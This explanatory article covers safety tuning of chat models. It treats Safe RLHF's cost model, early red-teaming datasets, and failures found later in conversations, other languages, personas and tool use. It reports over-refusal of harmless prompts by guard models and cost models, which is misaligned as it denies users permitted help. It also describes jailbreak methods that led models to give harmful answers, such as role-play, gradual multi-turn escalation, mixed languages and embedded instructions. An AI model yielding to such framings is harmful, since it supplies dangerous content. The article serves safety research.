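# Failures that early, single-turn English red-teaming data miss in safety-tuned language models

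## What is a cost model, and what happens in a red-teaming round?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them further to answer questions usefully and to decline to help with harm. Developers call the training to decline safety tuning. To find the remaining failures, they use red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the assistant produce harmful output. Developers measure the failures, train the model to avoid them, and repeat the process in rounds. The first rounds mostly used single questions in English. Many failures were found only later, in long conversations, in other languages, or when the assistant was given a persona, very long inputs or software tools.

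In one widely used design, developers train a network called a cost model on red-teaming data, then use its scores to train the assistant. The cost model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, above zero for harmful and below zero for harmless. If a harmful response gets a low score, the training does not discourage it.

### How human preferences tune a chat model

Before tuning, a language model continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 was given a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated web text.

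Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into an assistant in three steps. Developers first train it on questions paired with good answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which each person prefers, and fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits how much the assistant can exploit flaws in the reward model's scores. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, but it is still the main way to fit preferences that nobody can write down as a rule.

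The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. A gap of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward model can rank answers, but a score of zero has no particular meaning. This is a problem for judging harm because developers need to know whether an answer is acceptable at all, and the better of two answers can still be unacceptable.

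### Why Safe RLHF keeps two scores

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design described here because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and an annotator who gives one overall preference has to decide privately how to weigh them. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same Peking University group, gives the example of a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, where a thorough answer is very helpful and extremely harmful. Annotators therefore rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harm rankings.

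Dai and colleagues tested the idea by also having annotators label the first round's answers with the usual single preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the single preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. An assistant trained on the single preference became considerably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of an assistant trained with Safe RLHF.

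The gain in agreement is modest and may not hold for other datasets. In the larger version of *BeaverTails*, agreement on the two separate rankings was 62.39% and 60.91%, about the same as for Dai and colleagues' single preference. Agreement on whether an answer is safe was much higher, at 81.68%. People seem to find it easier to judge whether an answer is harmful than which of two answers is worse, which is a good reason to use both kinds of label.

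### The cost model's loss

Each training example for the cost model $C$ holds a prompt $x$, a more harmful response $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$. (The *w* stands for "win", which here means winning at harm.) Each response also carries a label $s$, which is +1 if annotators called it harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. For one pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)$$

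The first term is the same kind of comparison the reward model uses, and it shrinks as the more harmful response gets the higher score. The other two terms make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a harmless response with the same cost adds 2.13, so training pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero. When they replaced the cost model with a plain safe/unsafe classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

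Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe answer that ranks below four even safer ones may score above zero. This assumes that each label is counted once. In the loss Dai and colleagues published, each comparison includes the labels of both answers, so an answer's label counts as often as the answer is compared. The labels then outweigh the comparisons, and a safe answer whose score is free to take any value settles below zero. The objection therefore seems right for code that counts each label once but wrong for the published formula.

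Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 answers from the model that Safe RLHF had trained and scored them with its cost model, which rated 94 as safe. Human reviewers had confirmed at least 714 of the answers as safe, so the cost model flagged more than 600 acceptable ones. Dai and colleagues had found that a cost model trained on all three rounds classified about 86% of responses correctly on their own held-out data. The two results are difficult to reconcile, though Pandit and colleagues used different prompts, some of them adversarial, and were testing a competitor to their own method. The error they report is also one of refusing too much, whereas the failures in conversations and other languages are harmful answers that get through.

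### The constraint and the Lagrange multiplier

Ideally, every response would have a cost at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average:

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \;\le\; 0$$

Here $d$ is a safety margin. They set it to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the second and third, so in those later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Some answers can still be clearly harmful when the average meets this limit. For example, if 95 answers score −4 and five harmful ones score +10, the average is −3.3.

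Training then maximises the average reward $J_R$ minus $\lambda J_C$, where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. The algorithm adjusts it as training goes on:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

If the average cost is too high, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so the next updates give harm more weight. If the average cost is below the limit, $J_C$ is negative and $\lambda$ falls, so helpfulness counts for more again. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the step size in the later rounds, a $J_C$ of 2 moves $\lambda$ to about 1.08 and a $J_C$ of −2 moves it to about 0.92. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the changing multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results.

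Researchers have since changed the constraint in several ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one successor that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the threshold. All of these methods still need a reliable cost model. If the model gives a harmful answer a cost of −4, that answer lowers the average and weakens the pressure to stop producing such answers. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its harm signal from the original cost model, which the Peking University group released.

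### One round, in order

Each round begins with collecting prompts. Dai and colleagues took most of their first-round prompts from public safety datasets and did no red teaming in that round. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest version of the model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original set didn't cover. They also adjusted the proportions of ordinary prompts, harmful requests the model already handled and harmful requests it did not. Later datasets automate much of this work. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), models wrote 77.6% of the prompts from 30 examples for each harm category at three levels of severity.

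The current model then answers every prompt several times, at different levels of randomness. Dai and colleagues kept three to six distinct answers per prompt, which gives three to fifteen pairs to compare.

Annotators label the answers in two stages. They first check each question and answer together against 14 harm categories, including violence, fraud, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. A harmful question with a responsible answer can therefore count as safe. Annotators then rank the answers to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. About 70 of some 200 candidate annotators passed the entry test, and the researchers accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it.

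Dai and colleagues then refit both scorers, which they had built from LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The cost model distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. Each round had its own test data, so the drop may reflect harder cases as much as a weaker scorer.

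The last step retrains the policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the assistant) under the constraint. The full procedure trains three networks, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the memory and computing power this takes as a serious drawback. The next round starts from the retrained policy and red-teams it.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large improvement, but it applies only to single questions. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 categories, public datasets and a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations among the method's limits.

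### Harm categories and settings

A harm category is the subject of a harm, such as fraud or self-harm. A setting is the form of the interaction: one prompt, a conversation, another language, a persona, a long input or a tool call. Fourteen categories and six settings make 84 combinations, not counting mixed settings. A dataset of single English prompts can cover all 14 categories thoroughly and still leave 70 combinations empty.

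Most of the failures that later rounds found belong to familiar categories but appear in new settings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes tests that apply one list of risk categories across languages and capabilities, including long documents and web search. Meta wrote more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or capability. Its red team found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful output than single prompts.

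Tools are a partial exception because a model that runs code can do harm as well as describe it. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a separate classifier that checks prompts and responses while a system is in use), on 13 existing hazard categories and a new one for code interpreter abuse. In Meta's tests, the largest Llama 3 model complied with 10.4% of prompts that asked it to run malicious code.

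### What the evidence measures

Direct tests of a cost model, like the one by Pandit and colleagues, are rare. Much of the evidence on missed failures comes from other kinds of model. Some comes from safety reward models, which rank answers by safety but, if trained only on comparisons, have no zero point that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses such a model instead of human labels to judge multi-turn conversations. Other studies test guard models, and many test only the tuned policy. Meta trained Llama 3 for safety with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate scorer, so its results involve no cost model. Even when a scorer was used in training, a harmful answer from the policy does not show the cause. The scorer may have misjudged such answers, or it may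 never have scored them because no training prompt elicited them.

The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which a model gives a harmful response. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly refuses, which Meta measures with borderline prompts that sound alarming but have a safe answer. The violation rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. Adding Llama Guard 3 to the largest Llama 3 model cut English violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. False refusals can be even more common with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in one test set for agents.

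The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful response, but published figures often use another definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many studies count the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, which rises with the number of attempts. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One study the paper examines reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries per request and the rival had only one.

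Measured attack success rates also depend on the judge that decides what counts as harmful. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both produces average rates of 60% and 46% because its errors skew in different directions. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable. A gap between two settings is most informative when one team measured both with the same prompts, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors it had checked in each setting.

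## What did the first rounds' data contain, and what did it leave out?

Dai and colleagues took their first-round safety prompts mainly from a public set of safety prompts for Chinese language models and from red-teaming conversations that Anthropic, an AI company, released in August 2022. BeaverTails also used the Anthropic conversations, so three projects used the same material in turn. Comparing the three shows which gaps were in the original data and which arose when researchers processed it.

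### The Anthropic conversations

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States carried out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, then chatted with the assistant and tried to get it to behave badly. The researchers asked for four turns on a single topic, where a turn is one message and one reply. They didn't enforce a limit, and most conversations had one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

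Ganguli and colleagues trained a safety reward model on the workers' choices. It scored each reply in the context of the conversation up to that point. A four-turn conversation got four scores, and the researchers used the lowest, meaning the most harmful, to represent the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore had a learned harm score that took earlier turns into account before Safe RLHF's cost model existed.

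The collection is less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some repeatedly reused one template with a word or two changed. Most workers also had less reason to look for indirect approaches, because a plain harmful request often works on a model with little safety training. By the published counts, 27,109 of the attacks (70%) went to models that Anthropic had steered only with example conversations, 3,981 went to a system that generated 16 replies and showed workers the two least harmful, and 7,871 (20%) went to models that had been through RLHF.

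Reviewers tagged a random 1,000 conversations by subject. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse came up less often. Many conversations fit none of the 20 tags, which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that no fixed list will cover everything. Reviewers and workers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on the five-point rating and 0.49 when the researchers reduced it to success or failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

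In one cluster of 916 attacks, red-teamers tried to extract personal information. Before the public release, Anthropic removed every conversation in which an automatic filter detected something like an address or an identity number. The model probably invented much of this information, but the researchers couldn't check all of it. The filter would have removed mainly successful attacks, since their replies contained the addresses and numbers.

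Ganguli and colleagues report that their released data contain no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, although the researchers got harmful output this way while informally testing their RLHF model. They also saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and they suggest that mentioning code or recruiting more domain experts might have produced such attacks. Some workers who asked about weapons or chemistry may also not have known enough to label the answers accurately.

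The dataset's documentation doesn't specify the language of the conversations. All the workers were based in the US and the instructions were in English, so the conversations are presumably almost all in English.

### BeaverTails kept the opening question

Ji and colleagues started BeaverTails with more than 28,000 prompts from the Anthropic conversations and the Chinese safety set. They kept only the first question of each dialogue and added context when a question was too short or incomplete to stand alone. Alpaca-7B, a chat model that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA, then wrote several new answers to each prompt. The prompts average 13.61 words and the answers 61.38. A four-turn conversation thus lost three of its four user messages, all of the original replies and the worker's choices between them.

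Ji and colleagues describe the opening questions as carefully written to be provocative and deceptive. This seems too generous, because Anthropic had asked workers for a conversation, and a worker could open with something harmless and begin the attack in the second or third message. In those cases, BeaverTails kept the harmless opening and dropped the attack. Nobody has published a count of how often this happened, but some openings needed added context, which suggests that not all of them made sense alone.

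One reason to prefer single questions is that some messages in the Anthropic conversations, as Ji and colleagues note, have little to do with either helpfulness or harm. When they trained an assistant on that data, it often declined to answer or left out detail. GPT-4 judged its answers less harmful than the original Alpaca's in 66% of comparisons, compared with 83% for an assistant trained on BeaverTails with Safe RLHF. However, the two assistants also differed in training method. A third assistant, trained on the Peking group's own single-question data but with one overall preference instead of separate helpfulness and harm rankings, scored 69%, nearly the same as the assistant trained on conversations. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the separate rankings, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the conversations themselves made the results worse.

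The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 of them are different, because about three annotators labelled each pair. Those pairs answer 16,851 different prompts. *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on training guard models with conversations, lists the dataset as 333,000 question-answer pairs, which counts the repeats. Some subjects that were rare in Anthropic's sample are also rare in BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues name child abuse and animal abuse as underrepresented compared with violence.

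A Chinese labelling company recruited the annotators, who all had a college-level education and had passed an English test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data. They don't explain how they prepared the prompts from the Chinese safety set, or mention translating them. The labelled data is probably all in English, since they chose annotators for their English and the examples in their paper are in English.

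### The inputs to Safe RLHF's cost model

Dai and colleagues built on these sources in all three rounds. Their own red teaming added a limited number of prompts, but the weaknesses it exposed included role-play, which the Anthropic release lacked.

Dai and colleagues also limited each of the cost model's training examples, question and answer together, to 512 tokens in every round. (A token is a word or part of a word.) That was ample for data like BeaverTails, where prompts average 18.5 tokens and an average question and answer come to about 75 words, or roughly 100 tokens. But a conversation of five such exchanges would fill the limit, as would a document of about 375 words. They do not state whether they cut longer examples short or discarded them. They suggest extending the single-turn design to several turns as future work.

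Anthropic collected conversations, trained a harm score on them and published them before the Peking group reduced them to opening questions, so the common description of early safety data as purely single-turn is only partly right. Most of the conversations stopped within four turns, so even keeping every turn would have left little room for multi-turn escalation, where a conversation starts harmlessly and moves by steps to harmful content. The Peking group also could not have filled the gaps in role-play, code and other languages by processing the conversations differently, because the workers never supplied that material.

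### What later open datasets changed

Open datasets show only part of what companies train on. Red-teaming data can be embarrassing to publish, and Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that most organisations had strong incentives not to share it. By 2024, Meta was testing Llama 3 in several languages and on long documents, so private training data may well be broader than public data. The open datasets still matter because academic work on cost models depends on them.

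*PKU-SafeRLHF*, the Peking group's successor to BeaverTails, has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. It sorts harm into 19 categories instead of 14 and labels each harmful pair as minor, moderate or severe. Cybercrime and copyright have their own categories, whereas the BeaverTails annotation guide put hacking and copyright under financial crime and theft. Self-harm and child abuse no longer have their own categories. The new scheme lists suicide as an example under psychological harm and the exploitation of children as an example under sexual content.

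The group also changed how it produced the text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, tuned on the same instructions as Alpaca, wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and an "uncensored" version of another open model wrote 14%. The Llama model also lengthened prompts by inventing a possible reason for the user's request, which helped raise the average from 18.5 tokens to 28.1. For the answers, the researchers used newer models and filtered out garbled text, which had been a problem when they generated varied answers for BeaverTails. This reduced garbled or unclear answers by 32%. They also doubled the maximum length for training the cost model, to 1,024 tokens.

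These changes improved harmlessness. Evaluators preferred models trained on the new data to models trained on BeaverTails 86.5% to 92.3% of the time, depending on the base model. But every example in *PKU-SafeRLHF* is still one question with its answers. An invented backstory supplies a little of the context that a conversation would, but the cost model has no earlier replies to take into account. The researchers list the dataset's modest size and overlapping harm categories as limitations, but do not mention turns or languages.

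*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found a clear lack of non-English ones. One common remedy is translation. XSafety (2023) took 2,800 queries from existing single-language safety collections and put each into ten languages, for a total of 28,000. Machine translation was followed by two rounds of professional proofreading, and more than 99% of a random sample passed inspection. The method is reliable, but any subject missing from the source collections is missing in all ten languages.

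Multilingual safety training data remains scarce. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses XSafety as its only source of multilingual training queries. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only a few papers address multilingual data for safety training, while more offer tests. It contributes a dataset for European languages, but this is also single-turn, since each item consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

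Conversations have returned to safety datasets in the last two years, at first mostly for testing. SafeDialBench, a 2025 test set that *Defensive M2S* describes, has 4,053 dialogues and covers seven ways of attacking a model. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) provides 11,270 training conversations for models that handle both images and text. AI agents generated these conversations from scenarios in three existing datasets, one of which is an image-and-text successor to BeaverTails, and automated cross-checking removed the poor ones. The format is new, but the subjects are largely those of earlier datasets, and no human red team tried to find out which conversations cause a model to fail.

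A dataset can cover several languages and include multi-turn conversations but still lack harmful requests that arrive late in a conversation. *Multi-SFT* (2026), an open training collection from October, covers five languages, but its multi-turn conversations are everyday chat, and the safety parts that its developers generated pair one harmful request with one answer. For one of those parts, they split the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench, an older test set, into five blocks of 104, one for each language, so no prompt appears in more than one language. A model trained on the chat and these safety parts gets no examples, in any of the five languages, of a harmful request that comes late in a conversation.

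## What did developers find in later rounds?

By the second round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' model handled most of the harmful prompts in the public datasets, so they used red teaming to find prompts it could not yet handle. Meta and Microsoft have also published what their red teams found while testing successive versions of a model. Each team measured success differently, so the success rates are not comparable, but the accounts show which settings each team tested and where its models failed.

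### Safe RLHF's four types of failure

The researchers attacked Beaver-v1, the model from the first round, and then its successor, Beaver-v2, and sorted the attacks that worked into four types.

In "partial harmfulness", the model refuses a request but still gives harmful information, sometimes while explaining the refusal. In "scenario assumptions", the model takes on a role or accepts an imagined situation and gives an answer it would otherwise decline to give. "Contradictory analysis" covers prompts that ask only for the benefits of something harmful. Beaver-v2 rejected an unjust policy when asked directly whether the policy was beneficial, but sometimes argued for it when asked only for its advantages. "Complex text command embedding" covers prompts that dictate part of the answer's wording or format, or that place a harmful instruction among several others. In one example, Beaver-v1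 would not judge people by race but wrote a short program that did.

Dai and colleagues see partial harmfulness as a stage models pass through as they become both more helpful and more harmless. They attribute the other three types to language models' general tendency to follow instructions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also do not report how many attacks fell into each type or how often each type worked. They published five examples, four from Beaver-v1 and one from Beaver-v2. Beaver-v3, the final model, refused in all five.

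All five examples are single English questions on subjects that the 14 harm categories already covered, such as violence and discrimination. Only the form of the prompt or the answer was new. Ganguli and colleagues had found two of these forms, role-play and code, missing from Anthropic's 2022 release.

Beaver-v3's low rate of harmful answers, 2.45%, partly measures how well training repaired these failures, because some of the evaluation prompts came from the attacks on its two predecessors. The evaluation is a fair test of whether the repairs worked on prompts outside the training data. But the researchers report no red teaming of Beaver-v3 itself, so the rate gives little idea of what a new round of attacks would have found.

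### Llama 2's red team

Meta was already using more than plain English questions when it tuned its Llama 2 models, released shortly before Dai and colleagues published their paper. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote adversarial prompts that varied by risk category, such as criminal activity, hateful content or unqualified medical advice, and by attack vector, or style of question. The attack vectors included role-play, misspellings, false premises and languages other than English.

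These two dimensions correspond roughly to harm category and setting. Meta based them on known weaknesses of language models, so it did not need later rounds to discover that role-play and other languages could cause failures. It also revised the guidelines as it found new risks, so some entries may be later additions. Annotators compared several answers to each of their prompts and chose the safest, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on those choices. That model's training data should therefore have included some role-play and non-English prompts, though Meta does not give the proportions.

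More than 350 people red-teamed the model, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. Each worked in a group focused on one risk category or attack vector, and rated the degree of risk in every dialogue. The attack vectors included extended dialogues and non-English prompts, but the testers looked only for harmful answers in English. Touvron and colleagues describe the model's performance in other languages as fragile and advise caution.

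The failures testers described in Llama 2 resemble Dai and colleagues' four types. Early versions gave harmful answers without indicating that the content was a problem. Slightly later versions called the content inappropriate but still supplied it, which is a form of partial harmfulness. Meta reports that the latest versions no longer did this. Testers could also get past an early version's reluctance by asking for creative writing, adding unusual requirements, or presenting a harmful request in a positive light. Since the two teams tested different models, the overlap suggests that these failures are common in partly tuned models.

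Meta measured progress by the number of successful prompts that an expert could write per hour. On the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Unlike a plain success rate, this measure accounts for effort, but it also depends on the testers, who may get better with practice or run out of ideas. Meta also reused the prompts that had worked on earlier versions, and on average about 10% of them still worked after retraining.

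For the final safety evaluation, Meta collected 1,351 single-turn and 623 multi-turn adversarial prompts. Three annotators rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Multi-turn conversations tended to produce more unsafe answers across the models Meta tested, which included ChatGPT and several open models. Falcon, an open model that usually replied in a sentence or two, did particularly well on single prompts and much worse in conversations. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Falcon's developers may have tuned it on too few conversations.

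The gap between single prompts and conversations is only suggestive, because Meta used different prompts for the two settings and the multi-turn set may have been harder. Meta also warns that it wrote the prompts and judged the answers under its own content standards, which probably favoured its own models. That bias affects the ranking of models more than the comparison between settings, and the finding is more credible because models from several developers showed the same trend.

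### Phi-3 and Phi-3.5

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used to safety-tune Phi-3, its series of small language models. The developers assemble safety data, tune the model on it, and use automated benchmarks to choose a version for testing. A separate red team then attacks that version, and the developers use the results to decide which weaknesses to address in the next round.

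Phi-3's starting data included BeaverTails, some of it probably with new answers from GPT-4, so a fourth project used material from Anthropic's 2022 conversations. The developers then added their own data for failures the red team had reported. Phi-3's results, like Llama 3's, involve no cost model.

The Phi-3 red team planned for adversaries of two skill levels. A low-skilled adversary asks for harmful content directly, while an intermediate one uses published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, or gradually escalates a conversation. The team tested both in single prompts and in conversations of five or eight turns. GPT-4 played the low-skilled adversary in conversations, and people did the escalation by hand. The plan covered only English because Microsoft had not trained these models on curated multilingual data.

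After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average, measured on prompts that the red team had used. Haider and colleagues warn that the underlying percentages are inflated because testers wrote the prompts to elicit harm. The red team's reports also shaped the training data, so a large improvement on the same team's prompts shows that the developers fixed problems they knew about, but is weaker evidence about problems they had not found.

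A separate benchmark, in which GPT-4 simulated adversarial conversations, gave less encouraging results. When the simulated user tried to get round the safety training, GPT-4 found some degree of harm in 10.7% to 12.3% of the final Phi-3 models' responses. The rates for three similar models from other developers ranged from 11.4% to 15.6%, so Phi-3 was about as safe as comparable models on this test. These figures include responses with the lowest severity score above zero, so many of the failures may be minor.

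Phi-3.5, released in August 2024, added support for more languages, and Microsoft's red team tested the larger of the two new models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Fluent speakers translated the same direct requests into each language, tried well-known jailbreaks, and then tried role-play over several turns. The model usually refused the direct requests and resisted the jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English, but the team found no significant difference in the amount of harmful content. But in the multi-turn role-play, the model produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

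If Microsoft had tested only translated single prompts, it would have correctly found the model about equally safe in four languages but missed its main weakness. The team also set the role-play in scenarios specific to Dutch and Chinese culture, and the model produced similar content when they used English, so language does not seem to have caused this failure. However, the team gives no success rates and did little testing in languages with less training data, where Haider and colleagues say English safety training may not transfer as well.

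The automated results show a small gap between languages. When a test asked the larger Phi-3.5 model to continue harmful content, 0.4% of its English responses reached a severity of at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.7% to 1.7% in seven other languages. The highest of these rates is about four times the English one. On the translated XSafety queries, the smaller model refused 88% in German and only 60% in Japanese. This second gap is harder to interpret because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

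### Llama 3's red team

Meta's red team for Llama 3, also from 2024, included multilingual specialists who knew the safety issues of particular regions. The team tested capabilities one at a time and then together. It found that multi-turn conversations usually led to more harmful output, and that personas, role-play and hypothetical framing worked against the model. Several techniques kept working across successive versions, particularly in combination.

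Once gradual escalation had led the model to produce harmful content, the model could have trouble returning to safe behaviour. Meta expected this problem to become more common as models accepted longer inputs.

The team found that mixing several languages in one prompt or conversation easily led to more harmful output than using a single language. Prompts in languages with less training data could also produce failures, which Meta attributes partly to a lack of safety data in those languages. However, the answers were often poor, which limited their use to an attacker. Some apparent failures with slang and cultural references were harmless because the model had misunderstood the reference.

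Some failures were possible only because the model could use tools. Early versions sometimes made harmful tool calls along with harmless ones, and testers could get the results of searches that the model would normally refuse to run. Meta did not publish a success rate for any of these findings, so its account does not show how common the failures were.

The table compares the four projects by setting.

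| Setting | Safe RLHF (2023) | Llama 2 (2023) | Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 (2024) | Llama 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One English prompt | Four types of failure; harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% | 1,351 test prompts; fewer violations than in conversations | Phi-3.5 usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks | Hypothetical and fictional framing worked |
| Conversation | No test | 623 test prompts; more violations than with single prompts | Some harm in 10.7% to 12.3% of Phi-3's responses to simulated jailbreaks | More harmful output than from single prompts |
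| Another language | No test | Non-English prompts, but only English answers | English only for Phi-3; similar results in four languages for Phi-3.5 | Failures with mixed languages and those with little training data |
| Persona | Failure found before the second round | On the list of attack vectors | Multi-turn role-play worked in all four languages | Personas and role-play worked |
| Long input | No test | No test reported | No test reported | Separate tests and training |
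| Tool call | No test | Noted as a risk | No test reported | Harmful calls in early versions |

### System cards in 2026

Companies now publish much of this information in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, covers single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. On Anthropic's website, where the company supplies such instructions, the figure rose to 99.53% without any further training. Both figures combine the seven languages, so a weakness in one might not show.

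Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, had done better without a system prompt, at 96.34%. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail in an answer meant to reduce harm. This closely resembles the partial harmfulness that Dai and colleagues described in 2023 as a stage models pass through. Anthropic had also noted in the Opus 5 system card that some of the model's harm-reduction answers were longer and more detailed than they should be.

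The cases may be less alike than they look. Anthropic deliberately graded its test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Some people who work with drug users would consider such answers good advice. Even so, the pattern has lasted well beyond the partly tuned models of 2023, and it appears in single prompts, which early data covered best.

Anthropic also tests its models in conversations where a simulated user gradually tries to steer them towards harm. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated the conversations about tracking and surveillance, and found that the model raised concerns earlier than its predecessors. It added conversations on election integrity with Opus 5 and on influence operations with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 performed about as well in conversations as the earlier Claude Mythos 5, although its results on single requests were weaker.

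Some recent failures involve harm that arises only across several exchanges. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched on, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work. In the other ten, Anthropic's policy allowed each request on its own, but the answers might be harmful when combined. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model.

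OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than its predecessor in severe cases where the danger arises from the wider context and no request states it outright. In a separate post, OpenAI describes improvements to safeguards that take several conversations into account. In the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result covers only one subject and doesn't separate single prompts from conversations.

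### Why the failures appeared in this order

Developers found some failures later because models had gained new capabilities. Llama 2 could use tools without being trained to, and Touvron and colleagues mentioned the safety concerns and encouraged others to red-team this ability. By Llama 3, Meta was building tool use into the model and testing it. Llama 3 also accepted up to 128,000 tokens at once, compared with about 4,000 for Llama 2, so some failures that depend on very long inputs were impossible in the older model.

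For conversations and languages, the testers' choices seem to matter more. Anthropic collected conversations in 2022, and Meta's annotators were writing role-play and non-English prompts in 2023, so developers knew about these settings before most of them published measurements. Microsoft had a sensible reason for testing Phi-3 in English, but a model can often answer in a language that its developers don't officially support. Llama 2 had learned some of other languages from a small amount of text, so its red team could have looked for harmful answers in those languages.

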